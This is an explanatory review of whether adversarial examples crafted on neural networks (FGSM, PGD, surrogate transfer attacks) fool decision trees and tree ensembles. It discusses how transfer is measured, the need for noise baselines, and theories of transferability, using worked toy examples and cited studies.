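# Whether adversarial examples made for neural networks also fool decision trees

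## Decision trees, adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Most research on these examples concerns neural networks, and most attacks use the network's gradient, which measures how its error changes as each part of the input changes. Decision trees have no useful gradient, but an attacker can still compute the altered input using a neural network and then try it on a tree. If the tree also gets it wrong, the attack has transferred.

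The question matters because decision trees are widely used on tabular data, such as credit, fraud and malware records, and people can profit from fooling a fraud or malware detector. The developers of scikit-learn, a popular Python library, call boosted trees an excellent model for tabular data in the *Ensembles* section of its manual. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites large tree systems already used for fraud and malware detection.

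### How a tree reaches its answer

A decision tree sends an input through a series of comparisons. Each node compares one feature with a threshold, and the result decides which node comes next, until the input arrives at a leaf, which holds the answer. Here is an invented tree for loan applications, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- Node 1: is income at most 0.50? If yes, go to node 2; if no, go to node 3.
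- Node 2: is debt at most 0.30? If yes, the answer is "will repay"; if no, "will default".
- Node 3: are late payments at most 0.60? If yes, the answer is "will repay"; if no, "will default".

The tree sends an applicant with income 0.48, debt 0.35 and late payments 0.20 from node 1 to node 2 and predicts "will default". Late payments don't affect this result, and neither does the exact amount of debt, since debts of 0.31 and 0.95 lead to the same leaf. The output stays constant over a region of inputs and then jumps at a threshold.

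In a real tree a training algorithm picks the features and thresholds. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* sets out the usual method. At each node the algorithm takes the training examples that have arrived there, tries out candidate pairs of feature and threshold, and scores each split by

G = (a/n) · H(left) + (b/n) · H(right)

Here n is the number of examples at the node, a and b are the numbers that go left and right, and H is the impurity of a group, or how mixed its classes are. A common choice for H is the Gini impurity, Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ), where pₖ is the share of class k in the group. It is 0 for a group with one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two.

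Suppose ten past borrowers reach a node, five who repaid and five who defaulted. A split on income that puts four repayers and one defaulter on one side, and one repayer and four defaulters on the other, scores 0.32. A split on debt that puts four repayers on one side and everyone else on the other scores about 0.17. The algorithm keeps the split on debt because its score is lower, then repeats the search on each side until the groups are pure or too small, or the tree reaches its maximum depth. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each node without checking whether a worse split now would make a better tree later.

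A small change in the training data can produce a completely different decision tree. Tree ensembles address this weakness by combining many trees. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defined an ensemble in which each tree trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, and chooses from only a small random group of features at each node. Each tree casts one vote, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. On a letter-recognition data set, Breiman's individual trees had an error rate of about 19.8%, while the forest's was 3.5%.

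Boosted trees train in sequence, each one correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes the best-known implementation. Of the 29 winning solutions published on the blog of the competition site Kaggle in 2015, 17 used it. Each leaf holds a number instead of a class, and the ensemble adds up the numbers from the leaves the input reaches. If three trees give +0.8, −0.3 and +0.4, the total is 0.9, which a standard conversion turns into a probability of about 71%. People often call the method "gradient boosting". The gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the ensemble's current prediction, so it guides training but does not show an attacker which way to move an input.

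### Small changes and how to find them

If the loan applicant from the earlier example would in fact default, the tree's prediction is correct. Raising the income by 0.03, from 0.48 to 0.51, and leaving the other features unchanged makes node 1 send the application to node 3 instead of node 2. Because late payments are low, the tree then wrongly predicts "will repay".

The size of a change depends on the measure. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, and the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The two norms can rank changes in opposite order. In an image of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives an L∞ of 0.01 and an L1 of 7.84, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both. Most attacks in this literature limit the L∞ norm to a perturbation budget ε, so the attacker may change every feature, but none by more than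 ε. The permitted inputs form a box around the original.

Ordinary tree training does not account for that box. The score G depends on which side of the threshold each example falls, not on how far away it is. Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with ten points in two dimensions. The most accurate split, at 0.8, runs so close to the points that an attacker can shift them until all ten are misclassified. A split on the other feature has an accuracy of 0.7, which stays the same under attack.

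For neural networks the standard quick attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, y is the correct label, and θ is the model's parameters. The loss J is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient, ∇ₓ J, has one entry per feature, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. The sign function reduces each entry to its sign (+1, −1 or 0), so every feature with a nonzero entry moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

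This works because many small changes, each in the right direction, add up. In a linear model with n features and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of features even though no feature changes by more than ε. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Because this ε is a quarter of the brightness range, the changes are visible, but people can still read the digits.

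FGSM trades precision for speed. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, its purpose was never to find the smallest change that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes more care, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual benchmark:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

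Here xₜ is the input after t steps, and α is the step size, normally smaller than ε. The attack recomputes the gradient at each new position. If a step moves any feature more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves that feature back to the edge of the box. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients would be unlikely to do much better.

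### The transfer attack

Both formulas need the inside of the model, which makes them white-box attacks. Against a black-box target, where the attacker sees only the answers, a transfer attack goes round the problem:

1. Obtain a surrogate. The attacker trains a neural network on the same task, with data of their own or with inputs that the target has labelled for them.
2. Attack the surrogate. Since the attacker owns the network, its gradients are available, and FGSM or PGD can run as usual.
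3. Submit the altered input to the target and see whether it errs.

For the loan applicant, the surrogate network might also correctly predict default, with a loss that rises with higher income, lower debt and fewer late payments. FGSM with ε = 0.03 would then move income to 0.51, debt to 0.32 and late payments to 0.17, and the tree's prediction would change to "will repay". Only the change in income would affect the tree's prediction, because the original income was within 0.03 of a threshold. With ε = 0.01, income would reach only 0.49 and the tree would still correctly predict default, whether or not the network's prediction changed.

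Attacks usually become less effective when transferred, even from one network to another. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist attacks, and its accuracy stayed above 89% against their strongest white-box attacks and above 95% against black-box and transfer attacks.

Transfer also depends on what kind of error the attacker wants. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) distinguishes non-targeted transfer, where the target model only has to change its answer, from targeted transfer, where it must give the same wrong label as the surrogate. With only two classes, as in most credit or malware data, the two are equivalent if both models classified the original example correctly.

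### Counting success

Studies measure the success of a transfer attack in different ways, so their percentages often cannot be compared directly. A hypothetical test might use 1,000 inputs, with a neural network as the surrogate and a single decision tree as the target. An input has "fooled" the surrogate if the network classified it correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. For simplicity, this example assumes that the tree still misclassifies every input it misclassified before the attack.

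| Inputs | Number | Tree wrong before attack | Tree wrong after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled the surrogate | 600 | 100 | 360 |
| Did not fool the surrogate | 400 | 50 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 450 |

The same experiment gives different results depending on the measure. The simplest measure is the tree's error rate over all attacked inputs, which is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. Among only the inputs that fooled the surrogate, the error rate is 360 out of 600, or 60%. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls this second measure the fooling rate and describes it as the most popular. A study might instead report the fall in accuracy, which is 30 percentage points here, from 85% on the clean inputs to 55% on the attacked ones (the tree's robust accuracy).

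The 45% is the most misleading of these, because a third of it comes from the 150 inputs that the tree already got wrong before the attack. An attack that changed nothing would score 15% on this measure, and nearly 20% against a tree with the error rate of Breiman's individual letter-recognition trees. The fooling rate has the same fault, since 100 of its 360 errors were there before the attack.

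A stricter count drops those cases. *LOTOS* (2024) and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) define the transfer rate over inputs that both models classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the surrogate after it. In the example, that leaves 500 inputs, of which the tree now gets 260 wrong, or 52%. *LOTOS* argues that a looser count cannot support a fair comparison between settings, because it also depends on how accurate the two models are and how well the attack worked on the surrogate. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) also requires both models to be right at first, but it keeps inputs on which the attack failed against the surrogate. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) reports both a transfer rate and the target's accuracy under attack, which is probably the most useful practice for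 a reader.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), the first study to measure transfer to trees, defines transfer as the number of inputs on which the target's answer changes, but reports the percentage of altered inputs that the target misclassifies. The reported percentage therefore includes inputs to which the tree gave the same wrong answer before and after they were altered, which the definition excludes.

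In the invented test, the attack made the tree misclassify 40 inputs that it had classified correctly, although these inputs did not fool the network. Even with clean errors removed, any disturbance of that size might have caused these mistakes. A noise baseline checks this by measuring the tree's error when its inputs receive random changes as large as the attack's. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such noise often has little effect on a network because random changes mostly cancel out instead of adding up. A random change can still alter a tree's prediction by moving one feature across one threshold.

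## Why gradient attacks do not work directly on trees

A tree's thresholds cut the space of possible inputs into boxes, one for each leaf, and every input inside a box gets the same output. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, write the box of a leaf as

(l₁, r₁] × (l₂, r₂] × … × (l_d, r_d]

Here d is the number of features, and lⱼ and rⱼ are the lower and upper limits that the comparisons on the way to the leaf place on feature j. If the path never tests a feature, its limits are −∞ and +∞. A small invented tree with two features, x₁ and x₂, has four boxes:

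- Box A: x₁ ≤ 0.50. The answer is 0.
- Box B: 0.50 < x₁ ≤ 0.55. The answer is 1.
- Box C: x₁ > 0.55 and x₂ ≤ 0.60. The answer is 0.
- Box D: x₁ > 0.55 and x₂ > 0.60. The answer is 1.

The input (0.42, 0.30) lies in box A. Moving x₁ to 0.43 or x₂ to 0.90 does not change the output, so the derivative of the output with respect to either feature is 0. The derivatives are also 0 everywhere else inside the four boxes. At x₁ = 0.50 the output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative, but an input almost never lies exactly on such an edge because edges have no area.

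Probabilities don't help the attacker either. A tree in scikit-learn can return a probability for each class, but this is the share of that class among the training examples in the leaf, so it is also constant within a box.

FGSM returns the original input when applied to the tree, however large a change is allowed, because every entry of the gradient is 0 and the sign of 0 is 0. PGD doesn't move from its starting point either. If it starts from a random point near the input, as it often does, that random offset is the only change it makes.

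An ensemble has many more boxes than a single tree. An input falls into one box of each tree, and the ensemble's output is constant where those boxes overlap, a region that is itself a box. K trees with N leaves each have Nᴷ combinations of leaves, though many are impossible. For example, three one-split trees that test the same feature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have eight combinations but only four real intervals, because no value is both below 0.3 and above 0.5. A few hundred deep trees still divide the space very finely. In a forest of 200 trees, the share of votes for a class can change in steps of half a percentage point, so a graph of it may look almost smooth even though it is flat between changes.

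An attacker who cannot calculate a slope might try to measure one. An attack called ZOO does this by raising one feature by a small amount δ and dividing the change in the loss by δ:

ĝⱼ = ( J(x + δeⱼ) − J(x) ) / δ

The term eⱼ means that only feature j moves. On the invented tree, starting from x₁ = 0.42, a probe of 0.01 stays in box A and gives a slope of 0. A probe of 0.10 lands in box B and gives a steep slope. A probe of 0.15 passes over box B into box C and gives 0 again. Because the result depends on which box the probe lands in, it is a poor guide to how the attacker should change the input.

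### Flat is not the same as robust

Chen and colleagues warn that people may think trees are more robust than neural networks because trees are not smooth. Papernot and colleagues found that decision trees were the most vulnerable target for adversarial examples made on other kinds of model. Examples did transfer less well from one decision tree to another than between neural networks, and Papernot and colleagues suggested that this might be because trees have no derivative.

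*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives the clearest evidence against the idea that flatness protects trees. It compares two boosted tree models that tell the digit 2 from the digit 6 in MNIST, one trained normally and one trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. The normal model misclassified 0.4% of clean images, but an attacker making the best possible changes within that limit could raise its error to 89.6%. The robust model's error would rise from 0.7% to 3.8%. An exact solver computed the errors under attack, so they do not depend on the strength of any particular attack. Both models are equally flat and give FGSM no gradient to follow, so flatness cannot explain why one is so much safer.

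A weak attack can miss this kind of vulnerability. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) compared ZOO with Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, on two tree ensembles that detect phishing sites. The study averaged each model's accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average under ZOO | Average under Square Attack |
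|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 |
| Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 |

The boosted trees are much weaker than the forest under random search, but a security team that tested only with ZOO would choose them. ZOO did worse than Square Attack even though it used about 980 queries per input at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. In a separate test, the boosted model's score was the same after 200 rounds of ZOO as after 20. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute ZOO's poor results on the boosted trees to their flat leaves, and say that averaging makes the forest smoother. But a forest is also a step function, so ZOO's modest success against it must have come from probes that crossed a threshold, or from changes that amounted to random noise.

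The same problem is well known in research on defences for neural networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven seemed strong because their gradients were missing, wrong or random. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. The paper's warning signs include random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, and black-box attacks that do better than white-box ones. An ordinary tree should show both signs, even though it was not designed as a defence.

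*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) explains that a surrogate gets round the problem because a model can resist infinitesimal changes without resisting larger ones. In one experiment, an MNIST network was trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and then attacked with ε = 0.3. Examples computed on the network itself fooled it only 10.12% of the time, compared with 38.54% for examples computed on a surrogate, because training had mostly removed the network's useful gradients. A second network, trained with ε = 0.3, was harder to fool, and the surrogate's success rate fell to 1.31%.

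A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and gives the same output everywhere inside a box. An infinitesimal change to an input inside a box therefore has no effect, though a change of 0.08 may still alter the prediction. Because the gradient there is zero, it gives an attacker no direction to follow, but a surrogate model can supply one. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) computes FGSM and PGD on a convolutional network and feeds the altered records to a random forest. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) instead builds a smoothed copy of the trees and follows the copy's gradient.

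### A worked example

Suppose that the correct answer for the input (0.42, 0.30) is 0, as the invented tree predicts. The attacker has a neural network which, near this input, computes the score

s = 3·x₁ + 2·x₂ − 2.2

and answers 1 when the score is positive. The original score is −0.34, so the network is right as well. Both features have positive weights, and FGSM therefore raises both by ε.

| ε | Altered input | Network's score | Network's answer | Tree's answer |
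|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.42, 0.30) | −0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.07 | (0.49, 0.37) | 0.01 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 0.10 | (0.52, 0.40) | 0.16 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| 0.15 | (0.57, 0.45) | 0.41 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

The score rises by 5ε, so the network fails once ε exceeds 0.068. The tree first fails when x₁ has risen by just over 0.08, regardless of x₂. At ε = 0.07, the attack fools the network but leaves the input in box A. At 0.10, the input is in box B and the attack transfers. At 0.15, the input is in box C, where the tree is right again. The tree stays right until ε is just above 0.30, when x₂ passes 0.60 and the input enters box D.

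PGD would overshoot too. The network's gradient points the same way throughout this neighbourhood, so with enough steps PGD ends at the same corner as FGSM. Stopping as soon as the network misclassifies the input would not work either, because the change would be about 0.07, which is too small to fool the tree.

Similarly, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that barely altered photographs fooled the neural network used to compute them but transferred poorly to other networks, so they let the attack make larger changes. They also found that the sizes of change that succeed along a single direction can lie in several separate intervals. Repeatedly halving the range could therefore have missed the smallest successful change, so they searched for it in short, even steps.

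Overshoot makes experiments that vary ε harder to interpret. Athalye and colleagues argue that a larger budget should always raise an attack's success, and that if it doesn't, the attack is flawed. The example supports this, since a budget of 0.15 still permits the successful input (0.52, 0.40) but FGSM never generates it. If a tree's accuracy recovers at a larger ε, the attack has missed, and the tree is no safer than before.

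### When a transferred change flips a tree

An altered input leaves its box only if at least one feature on its path crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues point out that a feature can do this only if it starts within ε of the threshold. A path ten levels deep tests at most ten features, so at least 774 of FGSM's changes to a 784-pixel MNIST image have no effect on whether the image stays in its original box, though they may all have helped to fool the network.

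The attack must also move the feature in the right direction. If the network's weight on x₁ were −3 instead of 3, FGSM would lower x₁, and no budget would take the input out of box A, even though a change of only 0.08 would fool the tree. The attack's success on trees therefore depends heavily on whether networks' gradients tend to point towards trees' thresholds, which is a question for theories of transfer.

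After a feature crosses a threshold, the tree tests the altered values of other features, and the attack succeeds only if the input reaches a leaf with a different answer. Moving from box A to box C changes the leaf, but the answer stays 0. The attacker cannot see this on the surrogate, whose score rises steadily from −0.34 to 0.41 as the input passes through three boxes.

To change an ensemble's prediction, an attack has to change the output of enough trees. If a forest of 100 trees votes 70 to 30 for the right class, at least 21 of the 70 must switch to the other class. With boosted trees, the size of each leaf's value matters more than the number of trees that change. In the earlier example with a total of 0.9, replacing the third tree's +0.4 with −0.2 leaves 0.3, which doesn't change the prediction. Replacing the first tree's +0.8 with −0.2 gives −0.1, which does.

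A boosted model's prediction can change abruptly. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) describes an image that a boosted model classified as a 1 with 95% confidence. After a very slight change to the image's pixels, the model classified it as a 7 with 90% confidence.

### The noise baseline

At ε = 0.10 the attack in the worked example fooled both models, which looks like a clear case of transfer. Now suppose that the attacker has no network and tosses a coin for each feature, raising it by 0.10 on heads and lowering it by 0.10 on tails. There are four equally likely results:

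| Change to x₁ | Change to x₂ | Network's answer | Tree's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.10 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The network fails in a quarter of cases and the tree in half. A random change would have achieved much of what the network seemed to contribute, because the input was within 0.10 of a threshold and any change had an even chance of going in the right direction. With the reversed weight of −3, the transferred attack would do worse than choosing a direction at random.

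The gap between the two kinds of model tends to widen as features are added. In a linear network with n weights of equal size m, random signs typically shift the score by only about εm√n, while FGSM shifts it by εmn, which is 28 times more for 784 pixels. In a tree, if one threshold on the path is within ε of the input's value, random signs cross it half the time, regardless of the number of features.

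A transfer experiment on trees therefore needs a noise baseline, measured on the same inputs as the attack. In the invented test of 1,000 inputs, the attack raised the tree's errors from 150 to 450. If random-sign noise of the same size raised them to 400, the network's gradient would account for a net gain of only 50 errors. If the noise raised them to 170, the net gain would be 280 errors, and the transfer would be real and large.

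The transfer would also look much stronger if FGSM were compared with uniform noise instead of random signs, even though both change each feature by at most ε. Random signs move every feature by the full ε, as FGSM usually does, while uniform noise draws each change evenly from the range −ε to +ε. In the worked example, uniform noise makes the tree fail in only 10% of cases, because x₁ has to rise by more than 0.08 out of a possible 0.10, and makes the network fail in about 5%.

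### Features that share one value

In some data sets, a small perturbation can cross many thresholds at once. Scikit-learn's standard search places candidate thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the training data. For a yes/no feature stored as 0 or 1, the only candidate is 0.5, and no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can cross it. But if a pixel is black in most images and barely lit in a few, its two lowest values might be 0 and 0.004. The tree can then place a threshold at 0.002, which in effect tests whether the pixel is completely black.

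Counts behave the same way. Suppose a malware detector records how often a program calls a certain function, and most programs never call it. A threshold between zero calls and one call sits at 0.5. If the highest count is 1,000 and the developer rescales the feature to run from 0 to 1, that threshold becomes 0.0005. A budget of 0.01 sounds small, but it allows a change of ten calls.

More than 80% of the pixels in MNIST are exactly 0 or 1, and Andriushchenko and Hein found that almost all the thresholds in their normal boosted trees were very close to those two values. Most thresholds in their robust trees were between 0.3 and 0.7, so changing a black or white pixel by less than 0.3 would not cross them. For the normal model trained on the digits 1 and 5, several of the altered images shown in the paper change class after a change of 0.004 or 0.008 per pixel, about one or two steps of brightness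 out of 255. Others need a change of more than 0.37, so even this model was not fragile on every image.

Because the black pixels all start at 0, a single budget can push a large share of them past their thresholds at once. Papernot and colleagues used ε = 0.25 for the network in their experiments across kinds of model. At that size, every black pixel that FGSM raises goes from 0 to 0.25, far beyond a threshold at 0.002. Random signs raise about half the black pixels by the same amount. If a path tests ten different black pixels against thresholds this low, random signs have a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving the image in its original box. The image may still reach a leaf with the right answer, but the tree now classifies it using a largely different set of tests.

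High transfer rates to trees are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. In one experiment, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* compared 100 convolutional networks with 100 random forests as targets for examples from a single surrogate. The mean rate of targeted transfer was 0.08 for the networks and 0.74 for the forests. Targeted transfer requires the target to give the same wrong label as the surrogate, so random disturbance is a less obvious explanation than it would be for ordinary errors. It could still be the explanation if disturbed forests tend to predict one particular class. Testing the same forests with random changes of the same size would show how often such changes alone produce that label.

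## Theories of why attacks transfer, applied to trees

A change computed on a network can fool a tree only if it moves some feature across a threshold in the right direction, and it is not obvious why a network's gradient should point that way. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which attacks a random forest with adversarial examples made for a convolutional network, gives the usual explanation that models trained on similar data divide the input space in similar ways. The three main attempts to make that idea precise were developed for differentiable models, so each needs some adapting before it applies to a tree.

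### The size and direction of the target's gradient

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the target's loss on the altered input. Let ℓ be the target's loss, ℓ̂ the surrogate's loss, and δ the change that the attacker computes on the surrogate. If the change is small, or the target is nearly linear, then

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x)

The last term multiplies the change in each feature by the target's slope for that feature and adds up the results. The attacker wants this term to be large but knows only the surrogate's gradient, ∇ℓ̂. Suppose the budget ε limits the L2 norm, which is the straight-line length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares). The best change on the surrogate then follows the surrogate's gradient:

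δ = ε · ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖

Substituting this into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

Δℓ = ε · S · R, where S = ‖∇ℓ‖ and R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖)

S is the size of the target's gradient. R, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the attack would lower the target's loss. A white-box attack has R = 1, so R is the fraction of the white-box increase in loss that the transferred attack achieves. With ε = 0.5, S = 2 and R = 0.6, the target's loss rises by 0.6, compared with 1.0 for a white-box attack.

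The surrogate's complexity also matters, because a complex model's loss has many local maxima, which move when the model is trained on a different sample of data. An attack on such a model tends to reach the nearest maximum, which the target may not have. Demontis and colleagues measure this instability as the variance of the surrogate's loss across training sets. They expect better transfer from simple surrogates, such as models with strong regularisation, which penalises large weights during training.

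Their main experiment used MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. The surrogates were neural networks, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and two types of support vector machine, each in a complex and a simple version. Surrogates and targets trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. Within each type of model, the complex version had larger gradients and was easier to fool with a white-box attack. Attacks made on simple surrogates transferred better on average, and these surrogates worked about as well with a fifth of the training data. In a second experiment, on Android malware, alignment correlated at 0.69 with the ratio of the transferred attack's success to the white-box attack's success.

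### Random forests as targets

Demontis and colleagues also used two 30-tree random forests as targets, but never as surrogates. The table compares the forest whose trees had no depth limit with an unregularised neural network, using a regularised network as the surrogate. For malware, the error is the share of malicious apps that the model misses when it wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate ones.

| Data | Size of change | Network's error | Forest's error |
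|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 1% | 2% |
| Digits | L2 norm of 1 | 13% | 53% |
| Digits | L2 norm of 2 | 67% | 56% |
| Digits | L2 norm of 5 | 100% | 75% |
| Malware | None | 5% | 5% |
| Malware | 5 features | 27% | 6% |
| Malware | 10 features | 58% | 8% |
| Malware | 30 features | 89% | 13% |

A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 0.036. This ruined the forest's accuracy, while the network still classified most images correctly. Demontis and colleagues inspected the trees and found a node that classified an image as "8" if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 and as "9" otherwise. The attack had raised this pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because the attack alters nearly every pixel, it probably alters at least one of the pixels tested on each path through the forest.

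In the malware data, each feature is a yes/no property of an app, and the attacker could add up to 30 of the 5,000 properties but not remove any. Most trees in the forest never test the added properties. Even attacks made with the best of the ten surrogates got only 15% of the malware past the forest.

The 53% error on digits is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because about half the test images are 8s and a forest that gave every altered image the same answer would also be wrong about half the time. All ten surrogates produced an error between 43% and 53% at this budget, which suggests that the direction of the change hardly mattered. Demontis and colleagues report no noise baseline to test this. At an L2 norm of 5, however, the forest's error ranged from 51% to 78%, depending on the surrogate. The higher errors indicate that at least some of the surrogate's direction carried over,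 because disturbance alone is unlikely to make a forest give the wrong answer much more often than the right one when the two classes are equally common.

The prediction about simple surrogates also held for the forest. At the largest budget, the forest made more errors on attacks from the simple version of every type of surrogate than on attacks from the complex version, on both data sets. The biggest gap was for linear support vector machines on digits, where the forest's error was 75% with the simple surrogate and 53% with the complex one.

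The evidence is mixed on whether a more complex target is easier to fool. Limiting the depth of the forest's trees to eight barely changed its error on digits. But *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* found that, among boosted tree models that predict house prices, those with more trees or deeper trees were less robust, although all of the models were about equally accurate. It used an exact solver to check whether changing a house's area measurements by up to 160 square feet could shift the predicted price by $100,000.

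### Substitutes for a tree's gradient

The formula Δℓ = ε · S · R fails on a tree. The gradient is zero inside every box, so S is 0 and the predicted rise in loss is 0 for any budget. R becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Demontis and colleagues therefore left the forests out of their alignment measurements. A later guarantee in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) doesn't help either, because it depends on how similar the two models' gradients are and how smooth the models are.

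One substitute is the finite difference ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x), where δ is the change computed from the surrogate. This is always defined, but computing it means running the attack on the tree, so it can't explain in advance whether the attack will transfer.

Another is to smooth the tree first. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* replaces each comparison of a feature xⱼ with a threshold v by

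sigmoid( (xⱼ − v) / (τσⱼ) )

This function rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the threshold. Here σⱼ is a scale for the feature, and τ is a "temperature" that controls how gradual the rise is. A high temperature gives the attacker a usable slope but makes the smoothed model's predictions differ more from the real tree's. As τ approaches 0, the smoothed model approaches the original tree, including its flat regions. *FOCUS* (2019) also replaces thresholds with sigmoids to find changes that would alter a trained ensemble's decision.

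Averaging a tree's output over random changes to the input also smooths it. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, showed how to compute this average exactly for ensembles of trees that each have a single split. They wanted to prove that models were robust, but the average could also supply a gradient to compare with a network's.

The result depends heavily on the amount of smoothing. Take the invented tree with boxes A to D and the input (0.42, 0.30), and average the tree's answer over uniform random changes of up to w in each feature:

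- With w = 0.05, every nearby input is still in box A, so the averaged tree has no slope and R is undefined.
- With w = 0.10, a tenth of the nearby inputs fall in box B, and this share grows as x₁ increases. The smoothed gradient points along x₁. The network's gradient has the direction (3, 2), so R = 3/√13, or about 0.83.
- With w = 0.20, the range covers the whole width of box B, with room to spare on both sides. A slight increase in x₁ doesn't change the share of inputs in box B, and R is undefined again.

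The attack's budget would be a sensible choice for w. Nobody seems to have tested whether alignment between a network and a smoothed tree ensemble predicts transfer.

### The distance between two boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, compare distances instead of slopes. A model's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes. Starting from an input x and moving in a direction d, let m(f) be the distance at which model f first changes its answer. The gap between a surrogate f₁ and a target f₂ in that direction is

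|m(f₁) − m(f₂)|

If the attacker goes past the surrogate's boundary by more than this gap, the input has crossed the target's boundary too.

For two MNIST networks, the average L2 distance to the surrogate's boundary in the direction of the attack was 1.64, and the gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. When the target had trained on adversarial examples, the gap grew to 0.63. The attacker would then need a change of about 2.27, which is still less than half of the attack's limit of 5. For most pairs of models, the gap was also smaller than the distance to the boundary in random directions and toward the nearest image of another class. The boundaries therefore seem to be close together in general, not only in the direction of an attack.

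Tramèr and colleagues tested logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks, but not trees. Their measure still suits trees better than alignment does, because it needs only the model's answers. The distance to a boundary can vary smoothly with direction even when the model's output changes abruptly. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) likewise turns an attack that uses only the model's final answers into a problem that is usually continuous, and its method works on boosted trees.

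On the invented tree, FGSM moves both features up equally. In that direction, the network's boundary is at an L2 distance of 0.096 and the tree's is at 0.113, a gap of only 0.017. But the attack leaves box B at 0.184, so going well past the boundary can fail against a tree with narrow boxes.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* tests this indirectly, using altered images that sit just beyond the surrogate's boundary. If transfer depends on going past that boundary by more than the gap between the two models' boundaries, these images should rarely fool other models. They rarely fooled the other convolutional networks, but they fooled the random forests far more often. The likeliest explanation is that the forests' boundaries are much closer to the original images than the network's, so a change just big enough to fool the network is more than big enough to fool a forest. In that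 case the forests fail because they are fragile, and their boundaries need not resemble the network's. The correlation between an example's success on the networks and its success on the forests was only 0.24.

It is unclear whether the paper's transfer rates are for targeted or non-targeted transfer. The paper presents the networks' 0.08 and the forests' 0.74 as targeted, but in its first experiment, on the same networks, the non-targeted rate was 0.08 and the targeted rate was 0.02. If the forests' 0.74 is also non-targeted, random disturbance could account for more of it.

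### Fragile models that share no adversarial examples

Tramèr and colleagues also considered the stronger hypothesis that if two models are accurate on the same task and both vulnerable to adversarial examples, examples made for one will fool the other. If this were true, almost every ordinary tree ensemble would be vulnerable to attacks computed on almost any ordinary network.

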